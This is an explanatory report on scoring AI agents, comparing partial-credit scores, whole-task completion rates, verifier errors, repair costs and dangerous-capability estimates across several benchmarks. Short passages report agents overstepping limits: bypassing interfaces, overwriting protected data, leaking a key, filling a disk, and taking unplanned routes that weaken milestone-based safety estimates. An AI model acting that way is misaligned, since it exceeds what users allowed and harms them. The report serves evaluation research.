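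The formula works with any weights, as long as both averages cover the same runs and a completed task always scores exactly 1. If a benchmark counts a task as completed at 85%, completed tasks can score less than 1, and the formula underestimates u. *TheAgentCompany* gives half its credit for full completion, and for scores like this the evaluator has to recover the plain share of points before using the formula.

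A single average also doesn't show how much scores vary between tasks. A u of 54% could mean that the agent completed about half of every task, or that it missed one criterion on some tasks and barely started others. The second case would call for different improvements than the first.

### How verifier errors add up

Now drop the assumption of a perfect verifier. Suppose it wrongly fails 2% of the criteria that the agent meets, and that these errors are independent. Flawless work passes one criterion 98% of the time, and passes all 27 with probability

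0.98²⁷ ≈ 0.58

If a verifier wrongly fails 2% of met criteria and its errors are independent, flawless work on a task with 27 criteria gets an average partial score of 98% but fails the whole task 42% of the time. A 2% error rate is realistic, since Sauron, the most accurate verifier in the tests by Sanayei and colleagues, wrongly failed about 2.4% of met criteria. At Sauron's rate, under the same assumption, the flawless work would pass only about half the time.

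False passes don't build up in the same way. One false fail is enough to fail good work, but bad work passes only if the verifier misses every one of its faults. Let f be the chance of passing an unmet criterion and g the chance of failing a met one. Work with k unmet criteria passes with probability

fᵏ × (1 − g)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Suppose a grader wrongly passes f = 10% of unmet criteria and wrongly fails g = 2% of met ones, and its errors are independent. On a task with 27 criteria, work that misses one criterion then passes about 6% of the time (0.1 × 0.98²⁶), and work that misses two passes about 0.6% of the time. False passes therefore matter mostly when many tasks miss only one criterion.

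In the partial score, the two errors pull in opposite directions. The verifier credits a share 1 − g of the met criteria and a share f of the unmet ones, so it reports

m(1 − g) + (1 − m)f

Suppose an agent's true mean score on 100 tasks is 70%, with 20 tasks flawless, 40 with one fault and 40 far from done. The reported partial score is 0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 71.6%, which is close to the true score. But the verifier passes only about 12 of the 20 flawless tasks and about 2 of the 40 with one fault, so the reported completion rate is 14%, while the true rate is 20%.

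Like agents' misses, verifiers' errors can cluster. Pollanen (2026), in *The Price of Correlated Tests*, calculates the effect for a company that releases an AI model only if it passes every test in a suite. If each of 20 tests wrongly fails a good model 5% of the time, 36% of good models pass the suite when errors are independent. When errors are moderately correlated, 56% pass, because the errors tend to fall on the same models. But if each test wrongly passes a bad model 30% of the time, the correlation raises a bad model's chance of passing all 20 from about 1 in 29 billion to about 1 in 1,100. A verifier that accepts an agent's false claim on one criterion may likewise accept it on every other criterion that depends on the claim.

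Pollanen's main remedy is to let models fail a few tests. If errors are independent, requiring 18 passes out of 20 keeps 92.5% of the good models. This approach suits tests that all measure the same underlying quality. As Pollanen points out, it does not justify waiving mandatory requirements, such as sending the memo.

Another remedy is to check every failed criterion a second time and count it as unmet only if it fails again. If the second check were independent of the first, false fails would drop from 2% to 0.04%, and flawless work would pass 99% of the time. But false passes would rise from 10% to 19%, because the second check could miss a fault that the first one caught. In practice the gain would be smaller, because a verifier that reads a criterion too literally will probably do so again.

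### Why steady progress can look sudden

The formula pⁿ also bears on an older dispute about whether language models acquire abilities suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues in response that many of these sudden gains come from how researchers score the models.

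Schaeffer and colleagues assume that the chance p of a model getting one token right rises smoothly as models grow. If an answer has L tokens and counts only when all are right, accuracy is about pᴸ, which stays near zero for a long time and then climbs steeply. Edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to add, remove or change to correct the answer, is about L(1 − p) and falls steadily. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that token errors are not really independent, but they use pᴸ as an approximation.

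"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" compared two measures on arithmetic problems with the GPT-3 family. Exact accuracy on four- and five-digit answers jumped with model size, but the edit distance of the same answers improved smoothly. With more test problems, even the small models scored above chance, which the original tests were too small to detect. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of claimed emergent abilities appeared under two measures, both of which give no partial credit.

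The same thing can happen with rubrics. Suppose successive agents improve by five points at a time on tasks with 27 criteria.

| Mean partial score | Tasks completed, independent misses | Tasks completed, misses in groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.2% | 13% |
| 85% | 1.2% | 23% |
| 90% | 6% | 39% |
| 95% | 25% | 63% |

In the middle column, the first agent would probably complete none of 100 tasks and the last about 25, although the share of criteria met rises by the same amount from each agent to the next. Whole-task success rises much more gradually when misses cluster in the same tasks. Agents' misses do cluster strongly, so whole-task results should jump less than the formula for independent misses suggests.

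Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) challenge both the measure and the conclusion in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*. They point out that an answer of 2724 instead of 9724 is only one token off but wrong by 7,000. They also object that one of the smooth-looking plots uses a logarithmic scale, which makes a rise from below 10% to nearly 100% look modest. Some tasks, such as modular arithmetic, had already shown jumps under measures with partial credit.

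Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tracked models of three sizes through training. On two sets of multiple-choice exam questions, the models did no better than guessing until their average error in predicting text fell below a certain level, and then they began to improve. The same turning point appeared when the team measured the probability that the models gave to the right answer, which changes continuously. The scoring rule therefore can't have created the turning point, though the models improved steadily after it rather than all at once.

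In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation that draws on both sides. They trained hundreds of small models that differed only in their random starting points, and tested them on sums longer than any in their training data. At many sizes the models split into two groups, one that had learned the skill and one that had not, and the split remained under a continuous measure. The share of successful models rose gradually with size. A researcher who trains one model per size could therefore see a sudden jump when a model happens to fall in the successful group. The team found a similar split when they randomly reset the final layers of an existing language model in 80 different ways and trained each version further on a mix that included exam questions.

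These replies show that some jumps are real, but others still disappear when the same answers get partial credit. Schaeffer and colleagues never claimed that all jumps are illusions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sensibly suggests checking whether a jump remains when the measure changes. For agents, that means looking at the partial scores whenever the completion rate jumps.

Even partial scores can jump on a single task. Zhu and colleagues let an agent practise in a software environment and keep notes, then tracked its partial score on three desktop tasks. The notes built up gradually, but the score could rise abruptly once they covered the one obstacle holding the agent back. Averaging over many tasks would smooth out most of these jumps, unless the same obstacle had been blocking many of the tasks.

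## What do benchmarks that report both scores show?

An agent that meets half of the criteria in long rubrics could complete anywhere from none of its tasks to half of them. Published results show where real agents fall in that range.

### Long tasks on a desktop computer

Programs do most of the grading in *OSWORLD 2.0*, so verifier errors matter less there than in rubrics that a model grades alone. The benchmark has 108 tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent files an expense claim. It must follow the company's guidelines, match emailed receipts with bank charges, find the employee's details in an earlier report, and react to an email that arrives while it is working.

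The agents work on a real desktop with copies of websites for email, banking, team chat and other services. A task has 27.25 checkpoints on average, and the agent can meet them in any order. When the agent stops, programs inspect the files and the state of the websites. A language model judges only what a program can't, such as whether an email suits its context. The model's verdicts account for 11.5% of the total score and at most half of the score for any one task. They matched human labels on 98.5% of the checkpoints in a sample from 20 tasks.

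Two people completed each task to test it, and the team then ran several agents on it to find faults in the checks. The team looked for checks that gave undeserved credit, such as one that looked only at a route's waypoints and would accept a driving route when the task asked for a walking route. They also looked for checks that rejected good work over harmless differences in format.

The table gives both scores on the 108 tasks. "Batched" agents could take several actions per turn. A task counts as completed only if it earns the full score, so the mean score on unfinished tasks is u = (m − b)/(1 − b), where m is the mean score on all tasks and b is the share of tasks completed. The two Qwen-CUA rows come from *Qwen-CUA* (2026), a report by the Qwen Team and XLANG Lab on agents that see only screenshots and use only a mouse and keyboard.

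| Agent | Partial score | Tasks completed | Mean score on unfinished tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, batched | 54.8% | 20.6% | 43% |
| Qwen-CUA-Max | 53.3% | 21.2% | 41% |
| GPT-5.5, batched | 49.5% | 13.0% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.3% | 18.5% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49.1% | 13.9% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, batched | 48.9% | 18.2% | 38% |
| Qwen-CUA | 48.4% | 18.5% | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41.5% | 8.3% | 36% |
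| MiniMax M3 | 22.3% | 4.6% | 19% |
| Kimi 2.6 | 22.1% | 4.6% | 18% |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | 21.5% | 2.8% | 19% |

If Qwen-CUA passed 27 checkpoints per task independently, at its average rate of 48.4%, it would complete about one task in 300 million (0.484²⁷). It completed about 20 of 108, so the checkpoints it missed must be heavily concentrated in some of the tasks.

Five of the agents have partial scores between 48% and 50%, but their completion rates range from 13.0% to 18.5%. Two of the five are Claude Opus 4.7 with and without batching. Batching barely changed its partial score but raised its completion rate from 13.9% to 18.2%, a difference of about five tasks. Chance may explain some of that difference, but a partial score near 49% clearly doesn't determine how many tasks an agent finishes.

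A model that completes more tasks can also cost more per completed task. Claude Opus 4.8 with batching cost about $72 per attempt and $350 per completed task, while GPT-5.5 cost about $25 and just under $200.

Zhu and colleagues collected scores for newer models on an 82-task version. At least two of their older baseline scores match the results on all 108 tasks, so the rows may not be fully comparable. Their own system, RSIAgent, combines the open models GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3.

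| Agent | Partial score | Tasks completed | Mean score on unfinished tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.1% | 28.1% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.2% | 34.7% | 54% |
| RSIAgent without practice | 72.0% | 37.8% | 55% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | Not reported | – |
| RSIAgent with practice | 79.0% | 42.7% | 63% |

Newer agents fail fewer tasks and get further on the ones they fail. The best result, from RSIAgent, still leaves more than half of the tasks unfinished, and it was helped by the fact that RSIAgent could see the test task when planning its practice. For GPT-6 Astra and three other recent models, Zhu and colleagues found only partial-credit scores in the developers' reports and on leaderboards, which don't show how many tasks the models complete.

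### How the scores are spread over tasks

In *OSWORLD 2.0*, GPT-5.5 completed 14 tasks, scored zero on 20 and earned partial credit on the other 74. Its overall mean implies an average of about 53% on those 74. MiniMax M3 completed 5 tasks, scored zero on 49 and averaged about 35% on the other 54. The weaker model therefore scored zero much more often and also earned less credit on the tasks it partly completed.

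Tasks that are quick for people are often hard for agents. Of the tasks that take a person less than half an hour, only 11% had a mean partial score above 0.7 across five models, and 44% had a mean below 0.3. One reason is that some quick tasks depend on timing. In a hotel-booking task, a pop-up keeps moving, so by the time the agent clicks where its last screenshot showed the close button, the button is somewhere else.

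*LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports individual scores for 17 game-related tasks in WeaveBench, a benchmark that mixes graphical programs with the command line. Qwen 3.7-Plus, running in Claude Code, had a mean score of 0.52, but only one task scored close to that. Six scored 0.04 or less, and ten scored between 0.72 and 0.96. Claude Opus 4.7 had a mean of 0.68 and a more even spread, with one task near zero, seven between 0.35 and 0.61, and nine above 0.7.

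Ma and colleagues then added a manager, which hands out one subtask at a time, and an auditor, which checks the result before the next subtask begins. Qwen's mean score on the game tasks rose from 0.52 to 0.73, and the number of tasks it passed rose from 5 to 10. The two gains came mostly from different tasks.

Almost all of the rise in the mean came from the six tasks that had scored near zero. The pass counts are consistent with a pass mark of about 0.8, which only one of those six tasks reached. The other four new passes seem to be tasks whose scores rose from 0.72–0.75 to 0.83–0.86. An agent can therefore raise its partial score by avoiding complete breakdowns without completing many more tasks, and it can complete more tasks by fixing near misses without raising its partial score much.

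### Investment-banking work

Lau and colleagues tested AI agents on work that junior bankers hand to their superiors, such as a valuation model in a spreadsheet or a presentation for a client. They ran nine models in the same agent software, three times on each of 100 tasks. GPT-5.4 did best, and its results under increasingly strict measures follow.

| Measure | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|
| Weighted share of the rubric met | Just over half |
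| Tasks with a score above the bankers' pass mark | 16% |
| Tasks with every critical criterion met | 2% |
| Rated work that bankers would send as it stood | 0% |

The pass mark is based on bankers' ratings of the work on a five-point scale, which they gave without using the rubrics. No model's work received the top rating, for work ready to go out unchanged, so Lau and colleagues could not base the pass mark on that rating alone. They set it at the rubric score that best matched the top two ratings. The 16% is an estimate of how often GPT-5.4's work would need little or no editing, and its accuracy depends on how well the rubric scores match the bankers' ratings.

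The 16% is an average over the three runs. GPT-5.4 passed 13% of tasks in all three runs. If it had a 16% chance of passing each task, it would do so on only 0.4% of them. It seems to pass a small group of tasks almost every time and rarely comes close to passing a much larger group.

The critical-criteria rule does little to show which model is better, because Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 0% of tasks and the other seven models passed 1% each. The partial score separates the models much more clearly. GPT-5.2 outscored Grok 4 on 98% of tasks, and the nine models ranked in the same order in every run.

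These models are no longer current, so the levels are probably out of date. Later partial scores may also come from a different version of the benchmark. In the verifier tests by Dücker and colleagues, which used version 1.1, runs by Gemini 2.5 Pro and GLM-5 met 66% of the criteria on 24 tasks. Both models had scored below GPT-5.4 in the original tests. The 66% figure weights all criteria equally and covers fewer tasks, so it doesn't show that either model improved.

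### Where runs break off

A final score doesn't show when a run went wrong. For *OSWORLD-PRO*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had annotators label every step of agents' runs on 305 desktop tasks. Each task has a chain of subgoals, 9.2 on average, that the agent has to complete in order. One task is to build a financial workbook, write a report that refers to it, and put the workbook's chart into a presentation. For each step, the annotators recorded which subgoal the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was possible, and whether the step advanced or completed it.

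| What happened to the subgoal | Share of subgoals |
|---|---|
| The agent completed it | 65.3% |
| The agent made progress but did not complete it | 8.4% |
| The agent tried but made no progress | 1.1% |
| The agent tried, but the subgoal was impossible | 2.0% |
| The agent never attempted it | 23.1% |

For a task of average length, this comes to six completed subgoals, one failed attempt and two subgoals that the agent never attempted. The agent therefore never tried two thirds of the subgoals it missed. Many of these may have been within its ability, but it got stuck or stopped before it reached them. This is an example of the clustering of misses that makes real completion rates much higher than they would be if misses were independent.

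Agents also took more steps on subgoals where they got stuck, averaging about 19 for each one they advanced but didn't complete, compared with 6.2 for each one they completed. Wang and colleagues don't break the results down by position, so it's unclear whether runs tend to stop early or late in the chain.

In *OSWORLD 2.0*, agents often reach the end of a task and submit something wrong. In the purchasing task with changing rules, GPT-5.5 edited the workbook's underlying code and overwrote a protected row. Claude Opus 4.7 kept the workbook intact but missed an approval that had arrived by message. Both agents might have completed more of the task by comparing the finished workbook with the latest messages. Across models, agents spent less than 7% of their activity recovering from mistakes and repairing them.

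### Does a shorter list of criteria narrow the gap?

An agent has fewer chances to miss a criterion when the list is shorter. Comparing agents with similar partial scores helps show whether this matters in practice.

| Benchmark | Criteria per task | Agent | Partial score | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Pro | 9.2 | Qwen 3.8 27B | 54.9% | 32.1% |
| *OSWORLD 2.0* | 27.25 | Claude Opus 4.8, batched | 54.8% | 20.6% |
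| BankerToolBench | 150 | GPT-5.4 | Just over half | 2% |

The completion rate falls as the lists get longer, even though BankerToolBench uses the lenient rule of counting only critical criteria. Length may not be the cause, since there are only three benchmarks and they also differ in tasks and agents. OSWorld-Pro also has chains of dependent subgoals, which raise its completion rate by concentrating the misses in fewer tasks.

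Some benchmarks have much shorter lists of criteria. According to Lau and colleagues, the banking tasks in APEX-Agents, a benchmark of professional work, typically have fewer than three. If each task has two equally weighted criteria, an agent with a mean score of 90% must have completed at least 80% of its tasks. With 150 equally weighted criteria per task, an agent could get the same mean score without completing any.

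But a short list of criteria can make the two scores agree because it checks very little. The bankers who worked with Lau and colleagues reviewed APEX-Agents and a second benchmark, GDPval, and complained of oversimplified tasks and incomplete rubrics. If a task checks only whether one number is right, an unusable financial model can pass.

### Do the two scores rank agents in the same order?

Both scores are available for enough agents on four benchmarks to compare the rankings. An agent here is a model together with the software that runs it. Agents' Last Exam is a set of long professional tasks, and the scores used here are those Zhu and colleagues report for its 67 "near-term" tasks. The table gives Spearman's rank correlation between partial score and completion rate, calculated from the published scores. A value of 1 means the two scores rank the agents in the same order, 0 means the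 rankings are unrelated, and −1 means the order is reversed.

| Benchmark | Agents | Correlation, all agents | Correlation, top five by completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | 12 | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| WeaveBench | 16 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| *OSWORLD 2.0* | 9 | 0.88 | 0.30 |
| OSWorld-Pro | 14 | 0.79 | −0.30 |

Ranking all agents by partial credit gives a similar order to ranking them by whole-task success, mainly because both scores separate strong agents from weak ones. The two rankings often disagree among the top five. A correlation over five agents is very noisy, so its exact value means little, but the disagreement matters because people usually look at the top of the table when they choose an agent.

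The reversal in OSWorld-Pro goes beyond the top five. All four Claude models completed every feasible subgoal on more tasks than any of the three GPT-5.6 models, but all three GPT-5.6 models completed a larger share of the subgoals than any Claude model. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 finished 77.7% of tasks and 86.7% of subgoals, whereas GPT-5.6 Luna finished 74.4% of tasks and 93.2% of subgoals. The simplest explanation is that Luna missed fewer subgoals, but its misses were spread over more tasks.

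This result calls for caution for two reasons. First, Wang and colleagues don't say whether subgoals that an agent never attempted count as missed, and leaving them out would favour agents that stop early. Second, the judge was GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models being ranked. Wang and colleagues were reassured about bias because its scores placed it below four other models by completed tasks, but models from its own family take the first three places by share of subgoals.

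Judge errors could also partly explain why the best agents all score between 75% and 78%. Sol's verdict on whether the agent completed a subgoal matched the human label 94.1% of the time. If Sol wrongly failed just 3% of completed subgoals, independently, a flawless run with nine subgoals would have only a 76% chance of passing them all. Errors that clustered in the same runs would lower scores less, but differences of a point or two between these agents are still weak evidence that one is better.

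WeaveBench has an extreme case of the two scores giving opposite rankings, among its lower-ranked agents. GPT-5.5 in Claude Code passed about 17 of the 114 tasks and Qwen3.5-397B in another program, OpenClaw, passed one, so someone who wants finished work would clearly choose GPT-5.5. Yet Qwen had a slightly higher mean partial score, 0.318 compared with 0.299.

The choice of score can also determine which system a paper reports as better. Zhu and colleagues report that their system, RSIAgent, outperforms GPT-6 on Agents' Last Exam. RSIAgent has a higher partial score than GPT-6 Astra, 84.8% compared with 82.3%, but it completed 34 tasks while GPT-6 Astra completed 35. A gap of one task is too small to show that either system is better.

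### Passing every check and doing usable work

A completion rate depends on what the evaluator thought to check. Lau and colleagues warn that banking work that scores above 95% can still be unfit to send to a client.

*OSWORLD 2.0* separately checked a subset of its tasks for harmful side effects, which may not affect the score. An agent could publish a code repository as asked but leak a password-like key that someone had left in one of the files. Another agent saw that the computer had about 398 MB free and downloaded 372 MB of audio for a mixing task, which filled the disk.

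Agents also sometimes got results in ways the user might not accept. GPT-5.5 bypassed the visible interface in 27 of its 108 runs, for instance by changing a program's internal data or forcing a program to close. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 45 runs, mostly by changing system settings. Someone who only wants a formatted document may not mind, but a company may object strongly if an agent reuses login credentials to get around a payment page.

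The opposite mistake also happens, when a check fails work that some users would accept. In one WeaveBench task, the agent had to fix a document's heading styles using LibreOffice's menus. Qwen 3.7-Plus instead edited the file's code directly. The headings looked right, but it scored zero for not using the menus. A user who had asked only for consistent headings might have been satisfied, at least until the document needed further editing.

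## Which score suits which purpose?

Someone choosing between two agents needs a score that distinguishes them. Someone deciding whether to delegate a task needs to know how much work the agent will leave undone. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities want a warning before an agent first succeeds.

### Comparing agents

Whole-task success is a poor way to compare agents that complete almost nothing. If an agent completes a share b of N tasks, the standard error of that share (the typical size of its chance error) is

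√(b(1 − b) / N)

The standard error of a 2% success rate on 100 tasks is √(0.02 × 0.98 / 100), or 1.4 percentage points. An agent that completes 2% of tasks may therefore be no better than one that completes 1%. An evaluator would need roughly 2,300 tasks per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting such a difference.

Partial scores can be as noisy as completion rates. In the banking tests by Lau and colleagues, each model's average partial score varied by 1 to 2 points between repeated runs, about as much as chance could move a completion rate of 2%. But the models also differed far more in their partial scores than in their completion rates. In the same agent software, GPT-5.2 averaged 56.1% (with a standard deviation between runs of 0.2 points) and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 53.2% (0.5 points), while both met every critical criterion on 1% of tasks.

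Repeated runs don't show whether a different set of banking tasks would favour another model. Comparing the agents task by task helps, because a hard task tends to lower both agents' scores. GPT-5.4 outscored GPT-5.2 on 70% of the 100 tasks. Two equally good agents would each win about 50 tasks, give or take 5, so GPT-5.4 is very probably better at this kind of work. Claude Opus 4.6 outscored Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on only 54%, which could easily be luck.

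Partial scores can be precise but measure the wrong thing. An agent can gain points for formatting while its financial model stays unusable, and the top agents on a benchmark sometimes rank differently depending on which score is used. But when almost no agent finishes a task, there is little else to compare them by. As agents improve, whole-task success becomes the better basis for comparison. On 100 tasks, chance would rarely produce a gap as wide as that between success rates of 20% and 35%.

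Small differences in completion rate are doubtful even on large benchmarks. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified for *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. The completion rate from a single run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked, so a reported gain of 2 or 3 points may be noise.

### Deciding whether to hand work over

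An agent may be better than another and still not be good enough to use. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, accepts benchmarks for comparing models but warns that real-world ability is hard to infer from them.

Whole-task success is the obvious measure when nobody will check the agent's work, because nobody will notice an unsent email or a wrong figure. Even if someone will check it, they can't tell from a partial score of 90% which criteria the agent missed, so they may have to check them all.

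Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, estimated what this checking costs on professional tasks that took experts H = 404 minutes on average. Reviewing a model's draft took R = 109 minutes. Suppose an expert tries the model once and redoes the whole task if the draft isn't good enough. If the model takes M minutes and a share w of its drafts are good enough, the expected time is

M + R + (1 − w)H

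For GPT-5, M was about 4.5 minutes. Patwardhan and colleagues set w to 39%, the share of tasks on which experts preferred GPT-5's work to a human expert's. The expected time is then 360 minutes, so working with GPT-5 is 1.12 times as fast as working alone. GPT-4o, whose work was preferred on 12.5% of tasks, would have made the expert slower.

The model saves time only if wH is greater than M + R, which here means more than 28% of its drafts must be good enough. Below that, the expert spends more time reviewing drafts than the good ones save. This is a strong argument for looking at whole-task success, but it holds only if failed drafts are worthless.

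When other experts rated GPT-5 drafts that had lost to the human version, they most often chose "acceptable but subpar". About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including roughly 3% that were "catastrophic", a category that covers mistakes such as a wrong diagnosis. The formula therefore overstates the cost of repairing many drafts and leaves out the damage from a few.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, recalculated the speed-up without assuming a full redo. If repairs cost nothing, GPT-5 makes the expert 3.56 times as fast, so the true figure lies somewhere between 1.12 and 3.56. To see what this means for partial work, let r be the share of the original time that a repair takes:

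M + R + (1 − w)rH

With these review times, even an agent that never finishes a task saves time if repairs take less than 72% of the time needed to start over. So whether a nearly finished draft is useful depends on r, which neither score measures.

### What repairs cost

Few measurements of r exist. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), reviewers examined 15 code changes by an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. None was ready to merge. The reviewers estimated that a person would need an average of 42 minutes to fix each one, while the original tasks had taken developers an average of 1.3 hours. For the four changes that passed all the tests, the estimate was 26 minutes, about a third of the original time.

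That supports using drafts that fail as a whole, but the estimates are rough and the model is old. The reviewers could also compare each change with a finished human version, which people don't have when they delegate new work.

METR also recorded repair time in a trial with experienced developers in early 2025. According to Lijo's analysis of the data, developers spent 14.9 minutes per task on fixes after review when they were allowed to use AI and 9.7 minutes when they were not, but the difference was not statistically significant. METR (2026) notes in a progress report that such measurements have since become harder because many developers now run several agents at once.

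Agents can do some of the repairs themselves. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), an automatic checker found rule violations in code changes and passed its findings to the agent. This raised the average cost per change, including the checker, from $0.06 to $0.17 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and from $0.91 to $1.73 for Claude Fable 5.1. These increases are small compared with the cost of a developer's time.

Repairs are harder when a fix has to work with all of the user's earlier requests. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) gave agents a report of what had failed and allowed two revisions. Only 15.4% of the failed stages became fully correct.

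Some faults appear only after someone has accepted the work. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) tracked 6,774 code changes by agents after developers had merged them. The odds of a later fix were 1.62 times those for human changes in the same projects, and little at the time of merging indicated which changes would need one. The agent that made the original change also made about 70% of the fixes.

Lijo weighs time saved against missed faults by dividing the minutes saved per task by the number of extra faults missed per task. The result is the most time a fault can waste before the agent stops being worth using. If an agent saves 18 minutes per task and misses three extra faults per hundred tasks, the limit is 18/0.03 = 600 minutes per fault.

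In an older study that Lijo analyses, consultants worked on a problem that GPT-4 handled badly. Those given GPT-4 and some training in its use finished in 26.2 minutes, compared with 37.7 for those without it, but only 60.0% got the right answer, compared with 84.5%. Using the model saved time overall only if someone could catch and undo a wrong answer in less than about 47 minutes, a much lower limit than in the previous example.

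A misleadingly high score can make this problem worse. Lijo had Claude Sonnet 5.5 review short financial briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. When told the true error rate, it caught every wrong figure. When told the rate was 3%, it usually checked nothing, and 22.5% of all the briefs went out with a wrong figure. A manager who sees a partial score of 97% might make the same mistake, particularly if the missed criteria are the important ones.

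Whole-task success is the right score for unattended work. For work that a person will review, a trial should measure the total time until the result is usable and count the faults that remain. A partial score can replace such a trial only if all the criteria take about the same time to fix when missed. But an unsent email takes ten seconds to fix, while a wrong regional figure can mean redoing the totals and the memo.

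### Succeeding every time

A single attempt at each task doesn't show whether the agent would succeed again. If its chance of completing a task is p, and attempts are independent, the chance that all k attempts succeed is

pass^k = pᵏ

The chance that at least one succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, can make almost anything look good when k is large. Brooker (2026), in *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk*, points out that a 20-sided die has a 99.4% chance of showing a given number at least once in 100 throws. Pass@k is useful when someone can easily pick out the successful attempt, but not when an agent gets only one attempt, as when it makes a booking for a customer.

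For a whole benchmark, evaluators average these values over the tasks. Suppose one agent always completes half of the tasks and never completes the rest, while another has a 50% chance on every task. Both complete 50% on average. If each task is attempted 20 times, the first agent succeeds every time on half of the tasks, but the second has only about one chance in a million of succeeding every time on any given task. The first agent is much easier to use, because people can learn which tasks to give it.

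Microsoft's ThinkingBox measures whole-task success on 507 tasks in retail, travel, insurance and internal support. According to *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job*, grading depends mainly on the records the agent leaves behind, and a task passes only if every check passes. Each attempt starts from the same records, and a simulated user answers the agent's questions.

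In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran every model 20 times on every task. The GPT-5.4 figure for all 20 attempts comes from Microsoft.

| Model | Average success per attempt | Tasks passed in all 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 25.2% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

The first two models are practically tied on average success, but Claude Opus 5 had almost twice as many tasks that it passed on every attempt. GPT-5.4 passed 128 tasks on every attempt, failed 45 on every attempt, and had mixed results on the other 334.

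Most failures began with a tool error or a failed lookup from which the agent did not recover. On average across models, another 10% of failed runs ended with a wrong change to the records. A wrong change is worse for a business than no change, because someone has to find and reverse it.

Requiring 20 successes out of 20 can also be too strict. Grading errors add up over attempts as they do over criteria, so if 2% of good attempts were wrongly failed, a perfect agent would pass all 20 on only 67% of tasks. The number of attempts should depend on the stakes, since few people need 20 perfect results in a row from an agent whose work they will check.

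### Judging dangerous capabilities

Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, suits tests for dangerous capabilities because one success may be enough to do harm. Evaluators also want to detect these capabilities while success rates are still low. If an agent fails a task in all 100 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3%. At that rate, an attacker with 100 tries would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

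Counting completed steps gives earlier warning of danger than the completion rate does. An agent that used to fail at the first step and now regularly reaches the last has become more worrying, although its completion rate is still zero. But the last step may be the main obstacle, in which case a high step count exaggerates the danger. An evaluator therefore needs to know which steps the agent completes as well as how many.

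Phuong and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind, in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, turn steps into an estimate of full success. They divide a task into milestones that the agent must reach in order. For each milestone, the agent starts from a state in which the earlier ones are already complete. The estimated chance of finishing the task is the product

P(task) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × … × P(step n, given all earlier steps)

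This resembles the pⁿ formula but does not assume that the steps are independent, since each chance depends on the earlier steps having succeeded.

Suppose a task has two steps and the agent has a 1 in 20 chance of succeeding at each. It completes the whole task once in 400 attempts on average, so 100 full attempts would probably include no successes. Most would fail at the first step and provide no data on the second. If the evaluator instead runs 100 attempts at each step, they can expect about five successes at each. This takes about the same amount of computation, and the variance of the estimated whole-task success rate is more than nine times lower.

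A later test compared such estimates with true success rates on ten harmless tasks, using GPT-4o and an older model. The estimates were mostly accurate when a run counted as a success only if the agent reached every milestone in order. But when only the final answer counted, the estimates were generally too low, and the true rate lay outside the margin of error on seven of the ten tasks. On one task, the estimate was 39%, but the agent succeeded 79% of the time.

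The agents had found routes that the milestones left out. They guessed an intermediate answer, skipped a step or solved a problem in unexpected units. More capable agents will probably find more such routes, so a low milestone estimate is weak evidence that a model is safe. Milestone estimates work best when there is only one practical way to do the task.

Risk analysts need estimates for single steps too. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) requires a best estimate, along with the lowest and highest plausible values, for the probability that an attacker with access to a given model succeeds at a particular step. An average partial score can't supply these estimates, because it mixes the steps that a model makes easier with those it doesn't.

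### What to report

Because readers have different purposes, an evaluation should publish both scores and enough detail to interpret them. A short summary could look like this:

The benchmark has 100 tasks with 27 equally weighted criteria each, and a task counts as complete only if the agent meets every criterion. Averaged over three runs, the agent met 71% of the criteria and completed 22% of the tasks. It completed 15 tasks in all three runs. On a sample labelled by experts, the verifier wrongly failed 2% of met criteria and wrongly passed 10% of unmet ones.

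The success rule must be included because GPT-5.4's banking results were 16% under one rule and 2% under another. Readers also need the number of criteria and the verifier's error rates to judge how far to trust the completion rate. In this invented example, independent false fails alone could have lowered the completion rate from about 38% to 22%.

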